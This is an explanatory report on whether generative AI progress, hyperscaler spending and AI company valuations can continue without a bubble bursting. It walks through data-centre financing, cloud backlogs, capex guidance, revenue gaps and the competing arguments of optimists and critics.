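# Will frontier AI progress continue without a bubble bursting? Scaling, investment and the monetisation of generative AI

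## What is being forecast, and how money moves through the AI industry

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code and other material on request. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT brought it to a mass public in late 2022, and a small group of companies has since competed to build the most capable systems, known as frontier models. One way to improve a model is scaling, which means using more data, a larger model and more computing power, or "compute". Compute is expensive. The five largest cloud and data-centre companies, or "hyperscalers", are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. They are on course to spend over a trillion dollars on AI across 2025 and 2026, according to the *Annual Economic Report 2026* of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. Nobody yet knows whether AI products will earn the money back, and each year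 forecasters ask whether the boom can continue.

### Three forecasts

The question combines three forecasts, about progress, spending and prices. The first is that next year's models will do things that this year's cannot. The second is that companies will keep buying chips and data centres at the present rate or faster. The third is that AI shares will not crash and AI borrowers will repay their debts.

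Any one of these can fail while the others hold. Suppose a company has $10 billion in annual revenue from its model, spends $8 billion a year on data centres and has a stock-market value of $300 billion, or 30 times its revenue. The next year, its researchers build a much better model, revenue rises to $15 billion and data-centre spending rises to $12 billion. But investors had expected revenue of $20 billion, and they now value the company at only 15 times revenue, or $225 billion. Its value has fallen by a quarter even though its technology improved and its spending rose.

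Suppose instead that the researchers find a way to get the better model from half the chips. The company cuts its spending to $4 billion and shareholders keep their shares because they like the cash it saves, so only the spending forecast has failed. Or suppose the new model barely improves on the old one, but customers are still finding uses for the old one and the data centres are full. Progress has stopped in this case, but the company keeps building and its share price holds.

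Something like the share-price fall in this example happened in autumn 2026. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that frontier capabilities had continued to grow since July, while investors had repeatedly changed their minds about AI companies' future earnings. AI shares had fallen sharply, yet hyperscalers were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). But a few months is a short test, and companies that sold bonds in November may have been paying for data centres they ordered long before.

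The forecasts affect one another. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) names four factors that will shape the outcome: the industry's capacity to build, markets' willingness to finance it, what the models can do, and how fast businesses and households adopt them. Better models attract users, the prospect of users attracts lenders, and the lenders' money buys compute for the next models. A failure at one point therefore makes failure elsewhere more likely, though not certain.

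The price forecast also covers both shares and debt, whose prices can move separately. Economists at the BIS (2026) observed in January that share prices had run far ahead of pricing in the debt market. In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the business school, worked through a severe case in which AI-linked shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion of value. Lenders lose only $60 billion to $140 billion, because a solvent tenant still pays rent on a data centre after its own share price drops. Hepp presents this as a stress test and does not assign it a probability.

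### From the lender to the chipmaker

Following a single dollar through the industry is the easiest way to see who depends on whom. The amounts below are invented, except where a source is named.

Suppose a cloud company collects $10 in cash from its existing business over a year and wants to spend $11 on chips and data centres. Spending on long-lasting assets like these is called capital expenditure, or capex. Cash from operations minus capex is free cash flow, which here is minus $1, so the company has to find that dollar elsewhere. Hepp notes that the largest technology companies financed most of their capex from operating cash through 2024, but that has changed. If a pension fund lends the company the dollar for five years at 8% interest, the company owes the fund about 25 cents a year in principal and interest.

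The fund's risk depends on the borrower. A hyperscaler can repay the loan from its other businesses, such as search advertising, online shopping or office software, even if its AI business disappoints. Its shareholders would lose money long before its lenders did. A neocloud, a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips, has much less other income to draw on. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) write in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* that a neocloud needs three things: capital, a data centre and "offtake", meaning a customer's contract to take the capacity.

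Lenders to such companies often take the chips as security, which they can seize and sell if the borrower stops paying. These are mostly GPUs, processors that can do very many calculations at once. But faster chips displace them every two or three years, and nobody yet knows what a used one is worth, as Chicago Booth points out. The Bank of England found the evidence mixed, since rapid innovation could shorten the chips' useful lives but shortages have kept up demand for older ones.

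Often the lender's money does not go to the cloud company at all. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes the usual arrangement:

1. A group of sponsors sets up a separate company, or "vehicle", and puts in some money of its own. The hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake.
2. The vehicle borrows the rest from private-credit funds (investment funds that lend directly to companies) and other institutions, and buys or builds the data centre.
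3. The hyperscaler signs a long lease, and may add guarantees.
4. The vehicle repays its lenders out of the rent.

The hyperscaler makes many smaller payments over time instead of one large payment upfront, and most of the debt stays off its balance sheet. If the rent stops, the sponsors lose money first, then the lenders, unless a guarantee covers the shortfall.

In a real case that Hepp describes, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone created a vehicle in June 2026 to raise $35 billion of debt, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. If Anthropic stopped paying, the vehicle would sell the chips. Broadcom, which makes the chips, has promised to cover any debt the sale didn't repay. Senior lenders are relying on that promise, while junior lenders have a claim only on the chips. Hepp objects that Broadcom's own finances depend on AI chips, so its guarantee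 would be weakest when lenders needed it.

The cloud company, or its vehicle, now spends the dollar, perhaps 60 cents on chips and 40 cents on the building, power supply and cooling. The cash is gone immediately, but the accounts spread the cost over the equipment's expected life. Over five years, the cost is 20 cents a year. Over seven, it is about 14 cents, so the company's profit looks better although its cash is the same. Staff at the IMF estimated in April 2026 that the hyperscalers' accounts imply an average life of around seven years for all their property and equipment, and warned that advanced chips could become obsolete sooner.

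The chipmaker is in the safest position because, once the buyer has paid, it keeps its 60 cents whatever happens later. It can still lose the next order, which can be a heavy loss because a handful of hyperscalers provide so much of the supply chain's revenue. The engineering and construction firms that build data centres have comparatively weak balance sheets, and the BIS counts them among the companies most exposed if hyperscalers cut back.

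### From the customer back to the lender

So far the money has only gone out. It starts to come back when an AI laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic rents the chips. (Google and Meta train models in data centres of their own, so their shareholders carry the risks of both the laboratory and the landlord.)

Suppose the laboratory agrees to pay the cloud company 40 cents a year for five years. This is a compute commitment of $2, which the laboratory may owe whether or not it uses the chips. Out of each 40 cents, the cloud company pays the pension fund its 25 cents, spends 10 on electricity and staff, and keeps 5. If the laboratory defaults, the cloud company must find another customer or repay the fund from other income.

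Chicago Booth shows how a cloud company counts a contract as a backlog of orders, while the lender counts the same contract as evidence of future cash and the laboratory counts it as a purchase it has to make. All three are relying on the same payments. How firm those payments are depends on the contract's terms. A ten-year contract, for example, offers little protection if the customer can cancel it after 90 days.

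The laboratory uses the chips to train models and to run them, which is called inference. During training, the chips process enormous amounts of text and other data, and at each step the training software adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model to improve its output. During inference, those numbers stay fixed, and the chips calculate the answer to a user's request one "token" (a word or part of a word) at a time. The same chips can do both jobs, but customers pay only for inference.

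If the laboratory spends half its rented capacity on training, the other half, which costs it 20 cents a year, has to bring in 40 cents to cover the cost of all the chips, before any researchers are paid. A laboratory that is short of money can move chips from training to inference, which raises this year's revenue but makes next year's model worse. Each answer also uses chip time and electricity, whereas one more user of older software costs the seller almost nothing. The Bank of England cautioned that tasks with long chains of reasoning may use so many tokens that they become too expensive for widespread use.

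People and businesses pay for inference by subscription or by the token, and advertisers pay to reach users who may pay nothing. Laboratories usually report this income as annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A laboratory that took in $2 billion in December would report $24 billion. If its monthly revenue had climbed steadily from $0.5 billion in January, it would have collected $15 billion over the year. The annualised figure is a fair guide to future revenue only if December's customers stay.

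Financial commitments get longer at each step from the customer back to the lender. A subscriber can often cancel after a month, and an advertiser can move its budget elsewhere, but the laboratory has signed contracts for years of compute. The debt behind the data centres tends to run for more than ten years, according to the Bank of England. When customers stop paying, the laboratory's shareholders therefore take the first loss. The loss reaches the cloud company, and then its lenders, only if the laboratory cannot raise new money to pay for its compute.

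New money of this kind sometimes comes from the laboratory's own suppliers. In circular financing, a chipmaker or hyperscaler invests in a laboratory or neocloud, which commits to buying chips or compute. Suppose a chipmaker invests 10 cents in the laboratory, which pays it to the cloud company as rent. The cloud company spends it on more chips, and the chipmaker records 10 cents of sales, although no user or advertiser has paid for anything. The IMF warned that firms in such a circle may report inflated revenues because they are customers, investors and financiers at once. The chips are real, and the investment can still pay off if users arrive later. But if the laboratory fails, the chipmaker loses both its stake and its sales. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models these links. In its model, one firm's failure can spread to others, more so where the network is concentrated.

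A supplier can take on a similar risk without investing anything. In September 2025 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed to buy any data-centre capacity that the neocloud CoreWeave could not sell through early 2032, in a deal worth $6.3 billion. As Chicago Booth explains, this made lenders willing to accept CoreWeave's chips as security, and it left Nvidia with part of the risk that CoreWeave would not find enough customers.

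If all of these defences fail, the losses fall on the investors who supplied the money. Hepp expects private-credit funds and specialised AI-infrastructure funds to take most of the first permanent credit losses, and the money in those funds belongs mainly to pension plans and endowments. Banks have lent too, but mostly on terms that entitle them to be repaid before other creditors.

### How the question arose

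Talk of an AI bubble is almost as old as ChatGPT. A columnist for NDTV Profit (2026) traces the first use of the word by a mainstream commentator to February 2023, when Joshua Brown of Ritholtz Wealth Management published "The AI Bubble of 2023". Shares in the media company BuzzFeed had just tripled overnight on the news that it would make content with AI. As spending grew, the debate shifted from companies that had only announced an interest in AI to data centres and the debt used to finance them. The same columnist describes the present boom as led by capital expenditure, with real earnings and fairly moderate valuations. Others began to separate the technology from the investment. Bob Hutchins, a media executive interviewed in ITPro's *What might cause the 'AI bubble' to burst* (2026), expected a crash to come from poor returns, not from a failure of the technology.

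The forecasts for 2026 show how easily the three questions can be confused. In *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026), a list from the AI news outlet Transformer, managing editor Jasper Jackson said that a crash was highly likely and that AI itself was not a bubble. In the same list, editor Shakeel Hashim predicted that the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic would continue to soar.

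## The case that progress and spending will continue

The most optimistic position is that models will keep improving and companies will keep spending on them. Its supporters include AI laboratories, some investors and the managements of the big cloud companies. They argue that customers want more computing power than the cloud companies can supply, so these companies already plan to spend more in 2027 than in 2026. They say the companies can afford it because most of the money comes from some of the world's most profitable firms. In their view, the spending produces better models, which open new markets that need still more computing power. They also argue that no company can safely stop because its rivals would overtake it, especially if AI has begun to speed up AI research.

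All of these people gain if others believe them, so their sales, signed contracts and spending are better evidence than their forecasts.

### Demand and backlogs

Cloud sales grew very fast between July and September 2026. Sales at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rose 39% from a year earlier to $46.0 billion, its fastest growth in nearly five years (Amazon, 2026). Microsoft's Azure grew 48% to $33.2 billion, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German survey of the cloud companies for investors. Google Cloud grew 103% to $30.7 billion, although according to Exame's *Dona do Google amplia queima de caixa* (2026), part of this came from selling Google's own AI chips, which brings in money only once. Google Cloud's growth rate was up from 82% in the previous quarter (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026), and AWS's has risen for six quarters in a row, even though growth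 usually slows as a business gets larger.

Executives say their companies could have sold more. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that even $220 billion of capex would not meet the year's demand, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. La Gazette France's *La publicité ralentit chez Google, l'action dévisse* reports that Google, which had until now relied on its own data centres, has started renting capacity from other companies. Renting is better evidence of a shortage than statements to analysts, because it costs Google money.

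Customers have also signed contracts for later years. AWS has a backlog of $578 billion in contracts it has yet to fulfil, Google Cloud $561 billion and Oracle about $664 billion. Microsoft's is $677 billion, up 73% in a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*, but this includes other business products as well as Azure. At its third-quarter rate of sales, AWS would take a little over three years to work through its backlog, and Google Cloud about four and a half.

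The weakness is that a few AI laboratories may owe much of this money. A large part of Oracle's backlog comes from a handful of customers, such as OpenAI and Meta. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's share prospectus, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. These include at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The Amazon contract equals about a fifth of AWS's backlog. If Anthropic could not pay, several cloud companies would lose orders at the same time. Amazon and Google have also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so some of the demand they report comes from circular financing.

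In October 2025 an analyst asked Hood how concentrated Microsoft's backlog was, and she replied that it covered "numerous products" and "customers of all sizes", according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. A year later the chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Azure's growth came from both large and small companies. Amazon has new AWS contracts with Verizon, Stripe and NATO, and Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, as they did a year earlier.

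So the cloud companies do have other customers. But neither Hood nor Nadella said what share of the total those customers account for, and a sevenfold rise can start from a small base. Microsoft's backlog has also grown by $285 billion since Hood gave her answer, so the mix may have changed.

### Spending in 2026 and plans for 2027

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The table gives the figures in billions of dollars. "Guidance" is a company's forecast to its investors.

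| Company | Third-quarter capex | Change in a year | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | +118% | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | +114% | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | about +30% | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | +80% | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210 | +84% | 640 or more | 720–740 |

The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. To reach their guidance, they need to spend $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter, about what they spent in the third, so the forecast for 2026 is fairly safe. But not all of the increase in guidance since January buys extra capacity. Jassy said Amazon had raised its figure from $200 billion to $220 billion mainly because memory chips had become more expensive.

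The companies expect to spend more in 2027 but have given few figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly" and will give details with its next results. Some news reports put Alphabet's figure above $300 billion, but the remarks they quote from its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, do not include that number. Hood expects Microsoft's spending to accelerate between January and June. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down. That would be about 37% more than in 2026, less than half the growth rate of the past year.

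Oracle is the exception because it has already forecast a peak in its spending. It expects capex to be highest in fiscal years 2027 and 2028, which run to May 2028, and to fall the year after, according to the Taiwanese news site udn's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

A company that loses confidence can still cut its spending guidance within a quarter. Chips are the easiest thing to cut, because a company can stop ordering them sooner than it can abandon a half-finished building. About 75% of Microsoft's capex now goes on processors and other short-lived assets, up from 50% a year ago. This helps Microsoft earn revenue quickly, but it also makes its plans easier to reverse.

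Alphabet's contracts are the best evidence against a sudden stop in spending. At the end of September it had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Together these are more than five times its planned capex for 2026. They run for several years and cover energy and inventory as well as data centres, so only part of the money falls due in 2027. Alphabet could still grow more slowly than it plans, but stopping suddenly would be very expensive.

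Jassy himself replied by pointing to the size of the opportunity. He admitted that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but said that the opportunity was arriving now and Amazon had to meet it.

### Why Microsoft spent less than it had planned

Microsoft's October results showed capital spending of $45.2 billion for the quarter, below the $50 billion it had planned. Its head of investor relations said that outside suppliers had delivered some computing capacity late and that the company's overall plan had not changed, according to udn's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). Hood added that the suppliers rent out GPUs and that some of the capacity would now arrive in the first half of 2027.

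A late delivery can reduce a quarter's capex because Microsoft's figure includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat like purchases. A company records such a lease when it gets the use of the equipment, not when it signs the contract. Suppose a neocloud promises Microsoft $5 billion of computing capacity under a finance lease in September but delivers it in January. The $5 billion of capex then moves from the July–September quarter to the January–March quarter, even though Microsoft's order has not changed.

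The other numbers fit this explanation. Microsoft spent $4.8 billion less than it had planned for the quarter, and it cut its spending guidance for calendar 2026 by almost the same amount, from $175 billion to $170 billion. It expects to spend more than $50 billion in the current quarter. Azure also grew faster than the 44% that analysts had predicted, which suggests that customers were not losing interest. Investors seem to have blamed the suppliers, as shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius fell by about 5% after the results, while Microsoft's rose by about 4%.

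Still, one quarter's sales partly reflect contracts signed earlier, so a drop in demand would take time to appear in Azure's sales. If the explanation is right, the missing capacity should appear in Microsoft's spending by June 2027. The delay also shows that suppliers, as well as money, can limit a cloud company's growth, since it cannot sell capacity that they have not finished.

### Profits and new markets

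The companies doing most of the spending have large profits to draw on. In the third quarter Microsoft made an operating profit of $45.9 billion, Alphabet $40.6 billion and Amazon $28.1 billion. "We can fund this plan," Jassy told analysts. Hood said that Microsoft had access to debt markets it had not yet used, according to *Microsoft опубликовала квартальный отчёт*, from the Russian technology site ServerNews. But Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the quarter.

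Some investors think others are focusing on the wrong part of these businesses. Alphabet's shares fell by about 12% in a day after its advertising grew more slowly than expected. Dan Ives, a technology analyst who is optimistic about AI, replied that the cloud figures mattered more than the advertising figures that pessimists would stress. He is right about growth, since the cloud business produced $15.6 billion of the $25.2 billion in revenue that Alphabet added over the year. But Google Cloud earned $11.1 billion in the quarter, while search, YouTube and Google's other consumer services earned about $39 billion. Advertising still pays for most of the data centres, so a serious decline in search would weaken the argument that Alphabet can afford them.

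People who hold this view also expect the market to grow. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that AI will transform every sector of the economy more than electricity or the internet did (quoted in Saini and Wang, 2026, *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*). Jassy said that about 85% of the world's IT spending still goes on machines that companies run on their own premises, and that he expects that work to move to the cloud over 10 to 20 years (reported in IBTimes UK, 2026, *Amazon Earnings Miss Wall Street Targets*). He also said that customers who buy AI go on to buy more of AWS's ordinary computing and storage.

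Jassy concludes from this that AWS could have a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years, which he called an ambition and not a forecast. AWS's annualised revenue is now $184 billion. It would have to grow by about 40% a year to reach a trillion in five years, or by about 18% a year to reach it in ten. Jassy expects growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, so to reach a trillion in five years, AWS would have to keep growing by about 40% a year for another three years.

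The 85% figure is weaker evidence for AI than it looks, because a company doesn't need a better model to move its payroll system from its own server room to AWS. The use of new models is more relevant. The Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* reported that developers' use of Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in September, grew three and a half times faster in the first week than use of Gemini 3 did, despite limited capacity. Google's models now process nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for developers, more than four times as many as a year ago. This supports the claim that better models attract more use, but doesn't show that users pay enough to cover the cost.

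### Why a laboratory that stops would fall behind

Competition gives AI laboratories a further reason to keep spending. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Mowshowitz reads the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI that then builds the next generation. He says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

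The feedback makes a pause more damaging because the resulting gap grows over time. Suppose two laboratories each make 10 units of progress a year, and one stops for a year to save money. If research always goes at the same speed, the laboratory that paused stays 10 units behind. But if each year's model makes the following year's research 20% faster, the laboratory that kept going makes 10, 12, 14.4 and 17.3 units of progress over four years, while the other makes 0, 10, 12 and 14.4. The laboratory that paused is still only one year behind, but the gap has grown from 10 units to 17.3. If customers will pay only for the best model, that laboratory could lose most of its business.

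Claude already helps Anthropic run experiments, prepare training data, test for safety and write code, and each generation speeds up work on the next, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *אנת'רופיק מזהירה*. In September, Claude led 26% of certain research tasks on future models, up from less than 1% a few months earlier, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic estime que Claude pourrait bientôt s'auto-améliorer... en partie*. Anthropic wrote in an amended prospectus that it may soon reach a threshold in its safety policy, at which AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. It does not claim that Claude can design and train its successors without people. At Google, teams working on Chrome, advertising and search used Argon to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, although more code does not necessarily mean faster research.

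The argument supports continued progress more strongly than continued spending, because faster research may also reduce the number of chips needed. The companies evidently expect to use such savings to do more. Meta, for example, expects its AI agent Muse to become more than ten times cheaper to run within a year, yet in October it raised the lower end of its forecast for capital spending.

Competition can keep a company from slowing down even when it wants the whole industry to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on AI companies to develop powerful models more slowly, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not do so alone. The pressure extends to raising money, since the first laboratory to sell shares to the public would gain an advantage in securing chips, data centres and staff, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge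 Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026).

But pressure to spend does not guarantee a return. Suppose two companies each spend $6 billion on AI and earn $5 billion from it, so each loses $1 billion. If one stopped, it would avoid that loss but lose $3 billion from its older business as customers started moving to the other company. Both are therefore right to continue, even though they would have been better off if neither had started. Alphabet may be in a similar position, because AI products threaten its search business whether or not it builds them.

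The cloud companies reply that their AI spending is already paying off. Jassy said that operating margins were "rapidly improving on the AI side, too", according to AdExchanger's *Unrealized AI Investments Drag Amazon’s Income* (2026). Over a year, AWS's operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion, faster than its sales, and Google Cloud's operating profit tripled.

These profits are real, but they combine AI with older cloud services and reflect little of the cost of the newest equipment. Google spent roughly $33 billion on servers and networking equipment in the third quarter, but it spreads that cost over a useful life of about six years, which adds only about $1.4 billion to each quarter's expenses. Each new quarter of heavy spending adds another such charge, and Google's margins will fall unless its revenue rises quickly enough to cover these charges.

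## The case that AI investment is a bubble

Critics doubt that revenue can grow fast enough to cover these costs. In a bubble, prices or investment rise beyond what later earnings can support and then fall sharply. Some critics think AI fits this description because investors value the laboratories at many times their revenue, or because the data centres need more income than anyone can identify. Others point to the industry's dependence on one or two customers, the limits of the models, or earlier booms that ended badly. Each argument can be wrong even if the others are right. For example, investors could have overpaid for OpenAI even if it always pays its bills.

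### Prices many times revenue

At the start of 2026, OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $830 billion, and its annualised revenue had recently passed $20 billion. Jasper Jackson of Transformer pointed out that investors were paying about 40 times revenue for a company that was far from profitable. He accepted that AI might eventually transform the economy but doubted this would happen soon enough to stop investors worrying about their returns over the next few years.

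As a rough calculation, suppose OpenAI eventually keeps 20 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, and investors then pay $20 for each dollar of annual profit. The company would be worth four times its annual revenue, so it would need revenue of about $208 billion to be worth $830 billion. Investors who bought at that price would still have earned no return. To earn them 10% a year for five years, OpenAI would need revenue of about $334 billion, and more if it sold new shares along the way.

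Some fund managers acted on doubts like these. GQG Partners had sold all its shares in seven big American technology companies by early November 2025, according to Tangermann's *Terrified Investors Are Bracing for an AI Bubble “Reckoning”*. Blue Whale Growth sold its Microsoft and Meta shares, and its chief investment officer called some valuations "insane", especially those of private companies. Vincent Mortier of Amundi, another fund manager, thought there were clearly excesses but found it difficult to say which companies would lose, or when. BlackRock's Helen Jewell denied that there was a bubble.

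The usual reply is that revenue is growing very fast. In October 2026 Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion, and it had told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud*. The valuation was therefore about 30 times annualised revenue of $67 billion. But revenue had grown by around 50% in a single quarter, and after four more quarters at that rate the same valuation would be only six times revenue. Growth had slowed from 140% a quarter earlier in the year, though, and each further 50% increase requires billions more in new sales than the last. Investors who accept a high multiple are betting on growth, and the multiple alone doesn't show that they are wrong.

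### The missing revenue

The consulting firm Bain estimated in *How Can We Meet AI’s Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) that the industry would have to earn $2 trillion in annual revenue to fund the computing capacity the world is forecast to need by 2030. The forecast is 200 gigawatts, which would take about $500 billion of capital spending a year to build. Bain judged that cloud companies can sustainably put about a quarter of their revenue into capital spending.

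Bain then estimated how much of the money would be available if companies moved all their on-premises computing to the cloud and reinvested all their savings from using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research. It put those savings at about 20% of those budgets. The total was still $800 billion short. This figure is the result of a thought experiment, though people often quote it as a forecast of how much AI companies will fall short. Few companies would reinvest all their savings, which suggests a larger gap, but the calculation leaves out products that nobody sells yet, which could narrow it.

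A year later Bain's estimate was much higher. It now expects annual spending on AI infrastructure to reach as much as $1.5 trillion by 2031, which would require $6 trillion of revenue, according to Rai, in *Global AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion to justify data centres*. Existing services might bring in up to $1.8 trillion, leaving a gap of $4.2 trillion. ITPro's *Here's how AI could pay for itself* lists where Bain thinks the rest could come from:

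| Possible source | Annual revenue by 2031 |
|---|---|
| Search and advertising | $100–200 billion |
| Self-driving vehicles, drones and logistics | $400 billion |
| Robotics and simulation in industry | $900 billion |
| New products, such as drugs and materials | $2.7 trillion |

Almost two-thirds of the missing money would have to come from the last row, which is the hardest to estimate. Bain does not conclude that AI is a bubble. It thinks the industry could earn the money, but only with new products as important as those that smartphones and cloud computing brought. David Crawford, the report's lead author, warned that companies could build too little as well as too much (Bain, *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend*, 2025).

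The estimate depends heavily on the one-quarter ratio, which Bain calls ambitious but reasonable, according to InfoCom's *Η Bain εκτιμά ότι οι υποδομές AI απαιτούν αγορά σχεδόν 6 τρισ* (2026). If companies could spend 40% of revenue on capex, they would need $3.75 trillion in revenue and the gap would shrink to about $2 trillion. Microsoft's capex in the third quarter of 2026 was about half its revenue, but a company that can spend at that rate for a few years may not be able to do so indefinitely.

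The industry also needs $6 trillion of revenue only if it spends $1.5 trillion a year. If the new products don't arrive, companies will probably build less. At Bain's ratio, $1.8 trillion of revenue would support $450 billion of spending a year. That is close to the $497 billion that the research firm IDC expects companies to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026, although Gartner, which counts more kinds of equipment, puts the figure above $1 trillion. On IDC's count, then, existing uses of AI could come close to supporting today's rate of spending by 2031, but not $1.5 trillion a year.

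A shortage of revenue does not have to end in a crash, either. David Cahn, an investor at Sequoia, compared AI revenue of tens of billions of dollars a year with trillions in planned investment. But in *AI in 2026*, he predicted that data centres would be delayed while more and more people used AI. Such delays, like the late deliveries to Microsoft in the autumn, give revenue some time to catch up.

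Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against companies, proposes a test that comes sooner than Bain's. He looks at how much profit the hyperscalers add for each extra dollar they invest. Suppose a company invests another $100 billion and its annual profit rises by $8 billion, a return of 8%. If its lenders and shareholders require 9% on average, the investment has cost shareholders money even though profit rose. Chanos said on a podcast that this return peaked in 2024 and has fallen quickly since, according to 龙 in *“AI空头”思考*. If the decline continues, he expects the return to drop below the cost of capital by the middle of 2027, even for the best-placed hyperscalers.

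Part of the decline may be temporary. A half-built data centre counts as invested money but earns nothing, so the return falls whenever companies speed up construction. Chanos's forecast also assumes that a past trend will continue. But unlike most critics, he has named a date and a quantity that investors can estimate from company accounts.

### Dependence on OpenAI

Ed Zitron, a blogger and public relations consultant, argued in *The OpenAI Bubble* in July 2026 that the whole AI boom depends on one company, OpenAI. He wrote that ChatGPT's success gave the hyperscalers their reason to build, and that OpenAI accounted for $748 billion of the backlogs of Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. He estimated that it was also responsible for more than half of the world's spending on AI computing.

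Zitron expects OpenAI to run out of money because it needs tens of billions of dollars several times a year and has nearly run out of investors who could provide that much. Oracle and CoreWeave, which have borrowed heavily, would then lose a customer he thinks they could not replace. Lenders would stop financing data centres, and investors would abandon smaller AI companies because the best-funded one had failed. He compares OpenAI to Lehman Brothers, the bank whose collapse in 2008 set off a worldwide panic, and expects the crisis in 2027.

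For years Zitron also claimed that AI companies lose money on their paying customers. If that were true, growth would increase their losses instead of helping to cover their fixed costs. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* tests the claim against OpenAI accounts leaked to Zitron. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and spent $7.5 billion serving its customers. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after those costs, was 43%, up from 28% in 2024.

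Zitron has accused Anthropic of hiding some of the cost of running its models under sales and marketing. If OpenAI did the same, and its entire $5.73 billion sales and marketing budget went on running models, its gross margin would be about minus 1%. Even on this extreme assumption, OpenAI roughly broke even before research and administration costs and did not lose large sums on each customer.

OpenAI still made an operating loss of $20.9 billion, mostly because it spent $19.2 billion on research and development. At a 43% margin, it would have needed revenue of about $62 billion to cover its other costs, nearly five times what it had, and those costs are rising. Obsolete accepts that OpenAI might not earn enough to cover them. The accounts undermine Zitron's claim about customers, but they don't rule out OpenAI running out of money.

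His claim about concentration has held up better, although it has changed. By December, in *The Rot-Bomb Bubble*, Zitron (2026) described dependence on two companies. He cited a report that OpenAI and Anthropic together account for over $1 trillion, or at least 40%, of the combined backlogs of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. He also calculated that OpenAI provided about $24 billion of Microsoft's $34 billion in AI revenue in its last fiscal year. Anthropic's rise makes it less likely that one company's failure would end the boom, unless the same loss of confidence hits both.

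The damage would also vary between suppliers. Viram Shah, founder of the investment platform Vested Finance, argues in Mint's *If OpenAI becomes ‘Lehman Brothers of AI bubble’* that Microsoft could survive losing OpenAI because it provided about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue in the latest quarter. Oracle and the neoclouds would be in greater danger because they depend more on borrowing.

It is harder to say who would rent OpenAI's computing capacity if the company failed. The cloud companies report a shortage of capacity, which suggests that other customers would take some of OpenAI's. Zitron replies that OpenAI and Anthropic cause the shortage by using so much capacity. If he is right, the failure of either company could quickly turn the shortage into a glut.

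### Similar models and falling prices

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, bases his case on the technology. In *CONFIRMED*, he argues that investors value companies such as OpenAI so highly because they expect larger models to become artificial general intelligence, which could do the full range of human intellectual work. He thinks each increase in size costs more and improves the model less. He also thinks language models will keep stating falsehoods as fact, because they rely on the statistics of language and have no explicit store of facts to reason from.

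Marcus also argues that the laboratories train similar models on similar data, so none of them has a "moat", a lasting advantage that keeps rivals from taking its customers, and they have to compete on price. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) recalls that he has been predicting price wars since August 2023. In the podcast with Chanos, he said that no laboratory now stays ahead for more than two weeks and that token prices had fallen at least a thousandfold in two or three years. According to Fortune (2026), he has compared the business to airlines, which have high costs and small margins.

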